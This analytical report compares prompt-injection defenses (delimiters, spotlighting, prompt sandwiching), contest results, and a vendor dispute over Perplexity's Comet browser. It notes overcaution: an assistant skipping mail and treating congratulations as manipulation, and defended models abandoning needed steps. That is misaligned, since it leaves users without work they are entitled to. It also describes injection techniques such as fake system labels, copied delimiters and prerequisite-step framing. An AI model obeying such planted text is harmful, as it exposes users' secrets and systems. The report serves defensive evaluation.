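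### An attacker who keeps trying

Nasr and colleagues' October 2025 study tested 12 defenses, including StruQ, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Spotlighting, which corresponds to the delimiter advice, marks part of the input so that the model can distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues describe the version they tested as putting delimiters around the trusted text. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes spotlighting as marking the untrusted text, which is closer to the popular advice. Prompt sandwiching, a related defense, leaves the text unmarked and repeats the user's request after it.

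The researchers used four kinds of attacker across the 12 defenses. One followed the model's gradients, one learned by trial and reward, one searched through possible wordings, and the fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. The researchers tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching against the search and the human attackers.

In each round of the search, a language model proposed new wordings for the planted text, the researchers ran the agent on them, and a second model scored from 1 to 10 how close each had come to the attacker's goal. The better attempts guided the next round, up to a limit of 800 tries per scenario. The agents did simulated office and travel tasks in AgentDojo. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's request as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. This may explain why reminding the agent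 of the user's task helps so little, since the agent appears to be pursuing that task when it follows the attacker's request.

Nasr and colleagues summarize the results for both defenses with the same contrast, 1% under fixed attacks and more than 95% under the search. The results for individual models complicate it. For spotlighting they were:

| Model | Fixed attack, no defense | Fixed attack, spotlighting | Search, no defense | Search, spotlighting |
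|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |

The 1% comes from spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. The fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model even without delimiters, so most of the resistance comes from its training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate by only two percentage points. With prompt sandwiching on MetaSecAlign, the fixed attack succeeded 4% of the time, and the search raised that to 99%.

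The choice of attack affected the success rate far more than the delimiters did. Adding spotlighting to MetaSecAlign lowered the attack success rate by four points under the fixed attack and raised it by three under the search. With spotlighting in place, switching from the fixed attack to the search raised the rate by 98 points. A developer who had run only the fixed attack would have learned much more about that attack than about the defense.

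Spotlighting didn't slow the attacker much either. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically took 13 tries to find a successful attack without spotlighting and 14 with it.

GPT-5 Mini is the exception. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate against it from 75% to 47%, and prompt sandwiching reduced it to 69%. These results are hard to reconcile with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that defenses of this kind offer no improvement over an undefended model. They suspect that a larger search budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well. That may be true, but a defense that forces the attacker to search longer still offers some protection.

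The human competitors recorded 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. In 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. In the spotlighting challenge, the success rate per submission on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% without the defense to 43.7% with it, while on Grok 4 it fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. We can't conclude from this that delimiters make Gemini weaker, because the challenge used a single scenario and the submissions came from people of very different ability, who didn't know that a defense might be present.

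One objection is that both kinds of attacker could try repeatedly on the target and watch how it responded, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant may never see a reply. This matters for an agent that a company has built privately, but much less for a commercial product, because an attacker can buy a copy and practice on it.

### DataBoundary and a fixed list of attacks

A developer who posts as Whetlan kept seeing delimiters recommended in discussions of prompt injection but couldn't find anyone who had measured their effect. *I Tested Delimiter-Based Prompt Injection Defense Across 13 LLMs* describes the resulting test, DataBoundary, which covers 13 models and about 5,500 cases. The test appears to date from 2026, judging by the models it includes.

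In each case, the model had to summarize a document of about 1,000 words with an attack hidden in it. The attack was meant to make the model include a particular string of characters, known as a canary, and it succeeded if the canary appeared in the summary. The delimiters were random strings of 128 characters, so an attacker could not guess them.

The seven attack types were:

- a direct command to drop earlier instructions;
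- a false system label;
- a false claim of authority;
- a gradual shift from ordinary content to instructions;
- a copy of the actual delimiters;
- a canary disguised as a validation code;
- the same request repeated more than 25 times.

The models withstood 89.7% of attacks with delimiters and 60.7% without them. Delimiters therefore cut the attack success rate from 39.3% to 10.3%, or by about three-quarters, which is a large benefit for a defense that takes little effort to add.

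Attacks that copied the delimiters, as in Willison's first example, failed 89.3% of the time. Whetlan's test was harsh on the defense, because a real attacker would not know the random string. None of the seven attack types clearly matches Willison's second example, in which the attacker makes the task look finished. Of the four types for which Whetlan gives figures, direct commands, the crudest type, succeeded most often, at 13.7%.

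The wording around the delimiters mattered too. Whetlan mainly compared two instructions. The short one told the model to ignore anything inside the boundaries that looked like a command, and the longer one explained why the document might be hostile. Models resisted 96.3% of attacks with the short version and 89.1% with the long one. The gap was much wider on Kimi, a Chinese model, at 97.8% against 50%. Whetlan had expected the longer version to do better and has no firm explanation for the result.

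This makes the headline comparison harder to interpret. The models tested without delimiters also appear to have lacked the instruction, so the 29-point gain is the combined effect of both. A matched control would have kept the instruction and removed only the delimiters.

For Kimi, averaging the results for the two instructions gives exactly the 73.9% that Whetlan reports for the model overall, but the same calculation across all models gives 92.7%, three points above the reported 89.7%. Other instructions or uneven numbers of cases could explain the difference, but the post doesn't give the breakdown. Whetlan says the code and more than 5,500 records are public under the name DataBoundary. Neither is easy to find by that name, so for now the post is the only source for the percentages.

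Whetlan acknowledges other limits. The test covered only summarization and English attacks, and it used a setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, which few people use in real products. The scoring would miss a model that changed its behavior without printing the canary. It could also count a failed attack as a success. In the 2023 course example, the model mentioned panda bears while correctly summarizing the planted instruction, and a scorer searching for "panda" would have counted that as a successful attack.

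### What the average hides

The gain from delimiters varied widely by model in Whetlan's test, so the 29-point figure does not describe a typical model. Both Claude models withstood every attack with or without delimiters. Adding delimiters raised the share of attacks withstood from 32% to 100% for Grok 3-mini-fast, from 36.6% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 43% to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen Turbo withstood only 59% of attacks even with delimiters.

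The average therefore depends heavily on which models the tester included. Nine models like Claude and one like Grok 3-mini-fast would have produced an average gain of about 7 points, while one like Claude and nine like Grok 3-mini-fast would have produced about 61. Neither average would help a developer, who normally uses one model and needs to know how that one behaves.

Claude's perfect scores also don't show whether delimiters help it, because these seven types of attack were too weak to reveal a difference. A stronger attack might have revealed one, as the search did on GPT-5 Mini, which had completely withstood the fixed attack both with and without spotlighting.

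Seen this way, the three tests don't contradict one another. They used different models, attackers and tasks, and each answers a different question:

| Test | Attacker and task | Result with delimiters | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | One person with two inputs; summarizing | Both attacks succeeded | Can anyone get past them? |
| Nasr and colleagues | A search with up to 800 tries; agents using tools | Attacks succeeded in 47% to 99% of scenarios, depending on the model | Do they hold against someone who keeps trying? |
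| Whetlan | Seven fixed types of attack; summarizing | 10.3% of attacks succeeded, against 39.3% without delimiters | How many ready-made attacks do they stop? |

Delimiters are worth adding to an assistant that summarizes documents from the web, where many attacks may be crude copies of published ones. But they are a poor reason to let it send money, because an attacker who could profit from a payment will try more than seven kinds of attack.

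### Agents that use tools

Whetlan suggested testing attacks in tool output next, and hadn't seen anyone measure how well delimiters work there. Nasr and colleagues had already measured this for spotlighting, and several other groups published results in 2026.

In *PIBench*, Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) tested agents that assess loan applications. Their company, Taktile, was testing its own method, which puts tags around untrusted content and adds an instruction to treat it as data. Across 16 models, the method raised the share of attacks withstood from 93.2% to 97.7% overall, and from 93.8% to 100% for attacks arriving through tool responses. Results again varied widely by model. Four models withstood every attack with and without the method, GPT-5 Mini slipped from 100% to 98.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 72.7% to 91.8%.

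Three of these tests included Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their results differed. Delimiters raised its resistance by 63 points in DataBoundary and by 19 points in Taktile's loan assessments. In the human competition, the share of attacks it withstood fell by 15 points when spotlighting was on. A single figure for how much delimiters help this model is therefore meaningless without the task and the attacker.

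Taktile's team concludes that prompt injection is becoming "a narrow, well-bounded security problem". A test of 53 attacks written in advance is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since the company has an interest in the result.

A more independent test came from Vanderbilt University in October 2026. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run commands in a computer's shell, where a successful attack can change files or give an outsider access. They wrapped everything the agent read in labeled delimiters and added a reminder not to obey instructions inside them. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 58.2% to 25.7%, and the rate fell for each one.

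This is the best evidence that delimiters help agents with real tools, though the numbers are rough. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which attacks often worked; across their whole benchmark, attacks succeeded only 19.6% of the time on average. For four of the five models, they tested delimiters on only seven of the ten tasks, so some of the before-and-after comparisons cover different tasks. In a sample weighted toward difficult cases, their automated judge missed 24 of 60 runs that human reviewers had marked as compromised. The study used only fixed attacks, which did not adapt to the delimiters.

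Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that relied mainly on instructions. They put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow nothing else, and repeated this after every step. The attack success rate fell to 14.3%, lower than with delimiters around the untrusted text. Much of the benefit people attribute to delimiters may therefore come from the accompanying instructions.

Not every instruction works, however. Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person company called Revenant Systems, made about 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models, placing the attack inside a tool's result. In open models, a one-line instruction to treat tool output as data barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 97% to 99%. A longer policy reduced it to around half. Fisher's evidence is weaker than the Vanderbilt group's because he ran six trials per model in each condition and had to correct four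 scoring and design errors, including one that counted models as compromised when they had only mentioned the canary while refusing. But the two results can both be true, because a line written once at the start is a different defense from a reminder after every step.

Fisher also imitated the markers that models use internally to separate a tool's output from the user's words. Claude Opus 5 had ignored the plain attack in all six trials, but obeyed up to five times out of six when the attack included these imitations. In DataBoundary, false system labels never worked against models with delimiters. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Whetlan's models had a random boundary and an explicit warning, and were only writing summaries. But they suggest that the delimiters' perfect score against false labels would not carry over to every agent.

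An agent can also become easier to attack after its developer has tested it. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied versions of the personal agent OpenClaw that learn from their users' feedback. The users first asked the agent to read files and carry out the tasks described in them, and praised it when it did. Later they asked only for a report on a new file, in which an attacker had planted a similar task. For one model, 12 of these practice sessions raised the average attack success rate from 4.7% to 53.5%, though the attacker had no part in the training. Putting delimiters around tool output removed only about half of the increase.

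A model can also follow the popular advice too well. Dhouib and colleagues point out that tool output sometimes contains instructions the agent needs, such as a message telling it to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. They found that some models trained to resist injection stopped at such steps and left the task unfinished. Delimiters can have a similar effect. In the Vanderbilt tests, they lowered the share of tasks completed by 18.3 points for Gemma 3 12B, but by only 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, spotlighting lowered the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 57% to 39%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as before. A developer who adds delimiters should count unfinished tasks as well as blocked attacks.

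## What did 6,000 failed emails to one assistant show?

The testers who measured delimiters wrote or generated the attacks themselves. In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to do it instead. He set up an email assistant with access to a file of secrets, published its address, and offered a prize to the first person who could get the secrets out. By June about 2,000 people had made some 6,000 attempts, and none had succeeded. Willison (2026), who had been warning people about prompt injection for nearly four years, called this surprising in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. The result is good evidence that casual attacks on a strong model usually fail, but the contest favored the defender, so it is hard to conclude much more.

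### The contest

Irarrázaval built the challenge over a weekend and named the assistant Fiu. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, and read and summarized email. It could also open secrets.env, a kind of file where programmers keep passwords and access keys. The challenge site, HackMyClaw (2026), allowed any trick in the subject or body of an email, in any language. Contestants could try more than once but could not attack the server directly or flood the mailbox.

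*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reproduces the security prompt of about 15 lines. The prompt prohibited Fiu from revealing the file. It also prohibited Fiu from changing its own files, running commands or sending data elsewhere because of something in an email.

Fiu also had an instruction not to send any mail without its owner's approval, although the software would have let it. A winning email therefore had to get the model both to disclose the file and to break the rule about replying. Irarrázaval had originally planned for Fiu to answer everyone, but the traffic made that too expensive. He once had it send a snarky reply to the last 50 attackers. Otherwise, contestants whose emails failed got no reply and could only see that their message had appeared in a public log.

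The emails included fake security emergencies, compliance audits and messages from an OpenClaw administrator, and some were in French, Spanish or Italian. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Irarrázaval says blunt commands failed immediately, while fake support tickets and false claims of authority "got closer", though he doesn't explain how he judged that.

He reported results twice, and people often mix up the two sets of figures:

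| | February report | June report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | First three days | About four months |
| Attempts | 4,000 | About 6,000 |
| Participants | 1,600 senders | About 2,000 people |
| Cost of running the model | $200 | $500 |
| Leaks | None | None |

About two-thirds of the attempts came in the first three days, when the prize was still small. It started at $100, according to *Someone's Trying to Jailbreak My Cousins (And I'm Here For It)*, a blog post written in the voice of another OpenClaw assistant. Sponsors had raised it to $1,000 by 26 February.

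### An upper limit from zero successes

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of extracting the secret, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes. It comes to about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. (The Wilson formula that Wang and colleagues used for their reruns is slightly more cautious, and gives 0.064% for 6,000 attempts where this one gives 0.05%.)

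The answer depends heavily on what counts as an attempt:

| Unit | *n* | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Each person | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Each distinct strategy, if there were 50 | 50 | About 6% |

Even at the lowest of these limits, a determined attacker could still succeed. If one email in 2,000 works, someone who sends 1,000 has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9995^1000), and sending them costs almost nothing. An owner who read 0.05% as "practically never" could therefore be badly wrong, and the 0.05% limit already assumes that the 6,000 emails were separate tests.

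### Why the emails were not separate tests

Many contestants probably had the same ideas. A model that has refused one plain command to drop its instructions will most likely refuse the next hundred, so those hundred emails increase *n* but add little information. Counting distinct strategies would be fairer, but outsiders can't do this because the site's public log omits the text of the emails. The 50 in the table is only an illustration.

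Fiu also read its mail in batches, checking the inbox once an hour at first and later every three hours. Even hourly checks would total only 72 in three days, or about 55 emails per check. If emails in the same batch tended to succeed or fail together, the February result was closer to 72 tests than to 4,000, and the upper limit rises to about 4%.

Processing the emails in batches probably made the attacks easier to spot. When hentrep (2026) posted the challenge to Hacker News as *HackMyClaw*, a commenter called jimrandomh predicted on the first day that the defender would win for this reason. A subtle request for secrets.env is much easier to recognize among twenty crude requests for the same file. Irarrázaval agreed that batching affected the exercise and said he might someday create a new assistant for each email, which would cost more.

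Another commenter pointed out that batches can also help an attacker, and reported winning an earlier contest by confusing the model about where one contestant's text ended and the next began. Delimiters are unreliable because models can be confused in this way. Batching may therefore have hurt ordinary contestants while giving an expert another way to attack. Since nobody won, we can't tell from this contest how large either effect was.

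Fiu's memory also linked the attempts. Around the 500th email, Fiu recorded that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". It had plenty of clues, including emails congratulating it on reaching the top of Hacker News. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.

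An attack fails if the assistant skips the email, but that is weak evidence of whether the model would have obeyed it after reading it properly. An ordinary assistant might find one malicious message among a week of bills and invitations, without hundreds of earlier attacks to warn it.

### What Irarrázaval conceded and what he would change

Irarrázaval answered critics in hentrep's thread under the name cuchoi. He conceded that the exercise was "not fully realistic", because hundreds of suspicious emails put the agent on alert. But he defended the rule against replying without approval, since he expected most OpenClaw assistants to run that way. He is probably right, but the rule kept contestants from getting the feedback they needed to improve their attacks, so the contest mostly tested first attempts. Contestants sent an average of only three emails each.

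He also suggested that if the defender won, the lesson might be to have agents treat every incoming email as an attack. Another commenter asked how an assistant like that could handle a customer service inbox. A stranger might make it ignore real customers by telling it that it was being tested.

Fiu's behavior gives this objection some support. When someone emailed it a screenshot about the Hacker News ranking, it answered that congratulations could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. That suspicion is funny in a contest but would be a nuisance in an assistant that someone relied on. An assistant could keep the secret by ignoring all its mail, so the result doesn't show whether Fiu could still do useful work by the end. Irarrázaval didn't report whether it could, or how many harmless messages it dismissed.

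In his February report he said that, with unlimited credits, he would have Fiu answer every email, because an attacker can learn from each reply and build trust over several exchanges. He thought a patient person with 20 back-and-forth emails was more dangerous than someone sending 20 variations at once. VentureBeat cites tests of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could carry on a conversation. Jailbreaks aren't the same as injections, but the size of the increase suggests that a contest without replies could miss many attacks that work only over several exchanges.

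He also proposed trying weaker models to find where attacks start to work. This would help settle what the contest tested.

### Was it the prompt or the model?

The February report concludes that "simple instructions work", because 15 lines on what not to do had been in place and "that was enough". A few paragraphs later, it says that using Opus 4.6 was "probably why nobody succeeded". On launch day, Irarrázaval had told Hacker News that he kept the defenses simple to test the model's baseline resistance rather than his own prompt-writing.

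The contest had no matched control that could separate these explanations. Irarrázaval could have given the same emails to the same assistant without the 15 lines of instructions. The share that succeeded would have measured how much a short prompt adds, and if none had, the instructions would have deserved little of the credit. A random sample of the saved emails, each read by a new assistant, would have been enough to detect a large difference and would have avoided the problems with batches and memory.

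The little other evidence in the thread suggests that the model was why the attacks failed. A commenter called InsideOutSanta ran OpenClaw on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and had told it never to divulge secrets and to take commands only from its owner. It revealed secrets without being attacked, because it got confused about who it was talking to. This is one anecdote, and the two assistants surely differed in other ways, but it shows that telling an agent to keep a secret is not enough with some models.

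Some readers concluded more broadly that prompt injection is much harder than its reputation suggests. One of them, planb, complained that reporting on OpenClaw often confused prompt injection with a cruder danger, where users install malicious add-ons that directly tell the agent to do harm. The distinction is useful, and limiting the contest to email avoids the confusion. Another commenter replied that a test of one target, with one route in and a prompt written for this scenario, could show little about the range of situations OpenClaw assistants face in real use.

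Willison took a middle position in June. He said the result matched his impression that the labs' training had made injection attacks much harder to pull off. He still wouldn't recommend deploying a system in which an attack could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail. The results support his view better than they support the claim that "simple instructions work". He also attributed the resistance to the model's training, which Irarrázaval had set out to test, rather than to the prompt.

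### Schneier on cracking contests

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the general objection in his 1998 essay *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*. Companies at the time offered prizes to anyone who could break their encryption or firewall, then advertised the unclaimed prizes as proof of security. Schneier argued that they proved no such thing. The contests were usually unfair because contestants had less information than a real attacker could get. Nobody controlled the analysis, so ten people working a hundred hours each might have done a thousand hours of separate work or might all have tried the same dozen attacks. The prizes were also seldom large enough to attract skilled people.

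Irarrázaval's contest does fairly well on the first point. Contestants knew the platform, the model and the general content of the security prompt, which is more than many real attackers would know. They lacked replies, however, and a real attacker could have set up a similar assistant and practiced on it. (Contestants could have done that too, but it is a lot of trouble for $100.)

Schneier's point about uncontrolled analysis applies fully, and it is the same problem as the lack of independence in the arithmetic. His point about prizes also applies, because contestants agreed by entering to let Irarrázaval publish the text of their emails. Someone with a new and reliable method would have been disclosing it for at most $1,000 and some model credits, and might well have preferred to keep it secret or publish it under their own name.

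But Schneier also accepted that a well-designed contest can produce useful information, as this one did. A single leak would have proved that a stranger could defeat this setup by email. The absence of leaks is evidence against the idea that anyone with a little ingenuity could do it. If even one contestant in a hundred had been able to, we would expect about 20 winners among 2,000 people.

Ordinary contestants have also succeeded in other settings. TCM Security's *What Happened When We Invited Hackers to Break our AI Chatbot* describes a contest that drew 195,411 prompts to a chatbot instructed not to reveal a secret code. Some contestants extracted the code within a few prompts, while others needed hours. Unlike Fiu, this chatbot answered everyone, so the feedback may explain part of the difference in results.

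The contest also revealed problems that nobody had set out to test. Google suspended Fiu's email account because of the flood of messages and rapid automated requests, and Irarrázaval took three days to get it back. The cost of reading the mail kept rising even though most replies were a single line. The skipping began only after hundreds of messages, so a trial with ten emails would have missed it. These results suggest that an attacker who wanted to disable the assistant, rather than steal from it, might succeed.

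### Organized competitions and laboratory tests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives detailed results for what appears to be the large competition CAISI described, in which every model proved vulnerable. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and also met a standard for hiding it. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

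Even the lowest of these rates is ten times Irarrázaval's upper limit. At 0.5% per attempt, 6,000 independent emails should have produced about 30 leaks. The most likely explanation is that the participants could see the agent's whole conversation and averaged more than 580 attempts each, whereas Fiu's attackers averaged three and saw almost nothing.

The competition also gives a reason to discount many of the emails Fiu received. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models succeeded on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had worked on vulnerable models rarely succeeded on stronger ones. Contestants who copied a trick that had worked on an older or weaker chatbot therefore probably had little chance against Opus 4.6. Even a thousand such failures would be weak evidence that Opus 4.6 could resist an attack that someone had developed against it.

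*LivePI* (2026) is closer to Irarrázaval's setup because both use an OpenClaw assistant that can read and send email. The one in *LivePI* could also run commands on its server, browse the web, take part in group chats and transfer cryptocurrency. One of the attackers' goals was to make it disable the server's firewall and automatic updates, then confirm by email. According to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), which collects results for this benchmark, Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of five models, at 10.7%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 16.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 29.6%.

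Luck can't explain the difference between 10.7% and none. If each attack on Fiu had had a 10.7% chance of succeeding, the chance of even 50 independent attempts all failing would have been about 1 in 290. The two tests must have measured different things. LivePI gave attackers more ways to reach the assistant and more kinds of damage to attempt, and its assistant presumably hadn't been through hundreds of crude attacks first. The 10.7% figure is more relevant for someone who plans to give an OpenClaw assistant a wallet and a command line, even though the same model kept a secret from 2,000 people.

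Model developers publish injection results in system cards, which describe how a model performed in safety tests. Anthropic published attack success rates over 1 to 200 attempts for Opus 4.6, the model that never leaked Fiu's secret. VentureBeat reports that these rates depended heavily on the setting. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers who kept trying succeeded more than half the time, but in coding tasks none succeeded in 200 attempts.

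Newer models seem to resist prompt injection better, though the results still depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low success rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates for attacks that came through tools or outside content. Emails to an assistant belong to the second group. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for injections of this kind. That claim compares the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones, so an owner would still need to know the attack success rate and the number of attempts behind it.

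Laboratories also report tests in which no attack succeeded. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, quotes Anthropic's summary of a test it commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. The test targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in "auto mode", which blocks actions that look dangerous instead of asking the user about each one. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models.

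By the rule of three, 720 failed attempts give an upper limit of about 0.4% on the attack success rate. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so if repeated attempts at the same scenario tended to fail together, the limit is nearer 4%. Neither limit covers attacks unlike those tested, such as one that security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026. That attack didn't rely on the model obeying planted instructions, and he said it got past the same safeguard 80% of the time.

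OpenAI has acknowledged the same limit in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September 2026, it warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also said that readers should take into account evidence that the model could tell when it was being evaluated, as Fiu could by its 500th email.

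### Pliny against Matthew Berman's assistant

Irarrázaval's experiment left open whether a better attacker would have succeeded. Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, invited Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking new models within minutes of their release, to attack his own OpenClaw system, which had access to his email, files and passwords. *My AI Survived a Pro Hacker's Attack*, an account on the site Stork.AI, says that Pliny got five attempts and only an email address to work with. He failed, though he had put his chance of success at 80% or more.

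Gmail's spam filter blocked Pliny's first emails, so Berman set it to accept mail from Pliny's address. The emails then went to a scanner, a separate model that checked each one for malicious intent before the assistant could act on it. The scanner quarantined a huge message meant to run up Berman's bill, then a standard jailbreak, then an email written to look like the assistant's own internal reasoning. Ye and colleagues would have considered the last approach promising, since models infer the source of a text largely from its style.

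Berman then revealed that the system ran on Claude Opus. Pliny practiced on his own Claude account and wrote an email that mixed requests for personal information with harmless creative tasks, but the scanner caught that too. The source is inconsistent about when Berman gave this hint. In one place it comes after five failed attempts, and in another Pliny uses it to design the fifth.

Five failures are too few to rule out a success rate as high as 45%, assuming each attempt had the same independent chance of success. The spam filter accounts for some of the failures, and it may have protected Fiu too, since that inbox was also a Google account. Pliny had the skill that most of Fiu's attackers lacked, but made far fewer attempts than the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search.

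The Stork.AI account concludes that people should use the best available model as their first line of defense. This may be good advice, but the test doesn't support it, because Berman didn't try the same emails on a cheaper scanner. The test also provides almost no evidence about how well OpenClaw or Claude Opus resists injection when used as an assistant, because the spam filter and the scanner seem to have stopped nearly everything Pliny sent before the assistant could act on it.

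## What happens when a vendor says the finding is false?

Irarrázaval and Berman tested assistants they had set up themselves, so no company had much reason to dispute the results. Companies have more reason to dispute findings about their own products. In November 2025 the browser security firm SquareX reported that attackers could take over a computer through Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity. Perplexity called the report "fake security research", but it also switched off the feature involved. The two companies agreed on more of the facts than their language suggested, and mostly disagreed about which attackers a browser maker has to plan for.

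### What SquareX reported

Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, and adds an agent that can click, type and visit pages for the user. Much of the agent runs in extensions, small programs that add features to a browser. Browsers normally keep extensions in a sandbox, which stops them from starting other programs on the computer.

SquareX announced its finding in a press release, *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust* (2025). The release described an API (a set of commands that one program offers to another) that let Comet's built-in agent extension get around the sandbox. The API was for running local MCP servers, which connect a model to files and tools on the user's machine. According to SquareX, the API could start any program without the user's permission, and pages on perplexity.ai could trigger it.

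The demonstration used WannaCry, well-known ransomware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. SquareX's researchers turned on developer mode, a browser setting that allows extensions from outside the official store, and installed a malicious extension disguised as one of Comet's own. The fake extension used a Perplexity page to pass a command to the real agent extension, which launched WannaCry through the API.

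The weakness was in the ordinary software around the agent, so the attack should have worked about as reliably as any other software exploit. It was not prompt injection, because nobody had to fool a language model.

### From private report to public denial

Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* has the fullest account of the dispute between SquareX and Perplexity. Both companies also gave statements for TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims* and SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*.

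| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 November | SquareX contacts Perplexity privately. SquareX says it got no answer. Perplexity says it got a link to a document it couldn't open, asked for access and heard nothing more. |
| 19 November | SquareX publishes its report, a video and the press release. |
| By 20 November | Perplexity disables the API in an unannounced update. SquareX's demonstration now fails with the message "Local MCP is not enabled". |
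| 20 November | Perplexity rejects the finding and says it made the change out of an "abundance of caution". SquareX answers that the attack had worked without any consent prompt and that outside researchers had repeated it. |
| 21 November | SecurityWeek reports the quarrel, with statements from both sides. |

The two accounts of the private report could both be honest if SquareX sent an unreadable link and then missed the reply. Outsiders can't tell, because the news coverage includes none of the emails. The story also changed slightly as it was reported. SquareX's press release said it had not heard back, but SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity’s Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025) reported the same day that Perplexity "had declined to comment".

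### The API and the demonstration

The API certainly existed. Perplexity told TechRadar that it was "simply how Comet can run MCPs locally", and the company also disabled it. Earlier, in September, TestingCatalog's *Perplexity Comet to get local MCPs unlocking file access and app control* had reported signs of the feature in development versions of the browser.

Whether the API that SquareX reported was "hidden" is partly a matter of judgment. SquareX said that the extensions using it did not appear in the browser's list of extensions and that users could not turn them off. A separate study, Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, found three built-in extensions that Perplexity updates from its own servers and doesn't offer in Chrome's public store. Zenity described how the agent works but did not test the API.

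The demonstration almost certainly worked too. Perplexity objected that the video showed "a human doing what they claim the Comet agent is doing", and that anyone repeating the attack would have to turn on developer mode and install malware by hand. The objection is important, but it concerns how the attack started, not whether the ransomware ran. Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, replied that his team had never claimed that Comet installed the extension by itself. Perplexity's description of the report as "entirely false" was therefore too strong.

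SquareX said that three outside researchers had repeated the attack. That would have been its best answer to the vendor's denial, but the coverage doesn't name the researchers or describe their setups, so for now the replications are only SquareX's claim. The researchers may have written their own version of the attack or run SquareX's code, and they may also have started from developer mode. Comet's update prevented later checks on the current version, and an old working copy would be hard to keep because Comet's extensions update automatically.

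Outsiders can inspect the evidence of the update more easily. Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control* includes a screenshot of the failed demonstration, and Perplexity confirmed that it had made the change.

### What the attacker already needed

Perplexity's strongest argument was about the access the attack requires. Someone who can persuade a user to turn on developer mode and install a malicious extension may also be able to persuade them to run a malicious program, which wouldn't need Comet's API. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another browser security company, said in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* that the attack "requires clearing a significant bar".

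SquareX replied that it had used the fake extension only so that it could demonstrate the API without breaking into Perplexity. It expected real attackers to use cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an outsider run code inside someone else's web page, or to tamper with traffic between the user and Perplexity. Either would need much less help from the victim. SquareX demonstrated neither, so its case for a realistic attack depended on Perplexity having some other flaw.

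*Securing Perplexity's AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025) describes how another security company, Hacktron, had already found an XSS flaw on a minor Perplexity website. Comet's extension accepted messages from every site under perplexity.ai, so the flaw let Hacktron's researchers read a page from a user's Gmail account and make the agent change the user's Perplexity username. They reported it on 19 August 2025. Perplexity fixed it within a day and paid them $6,000.

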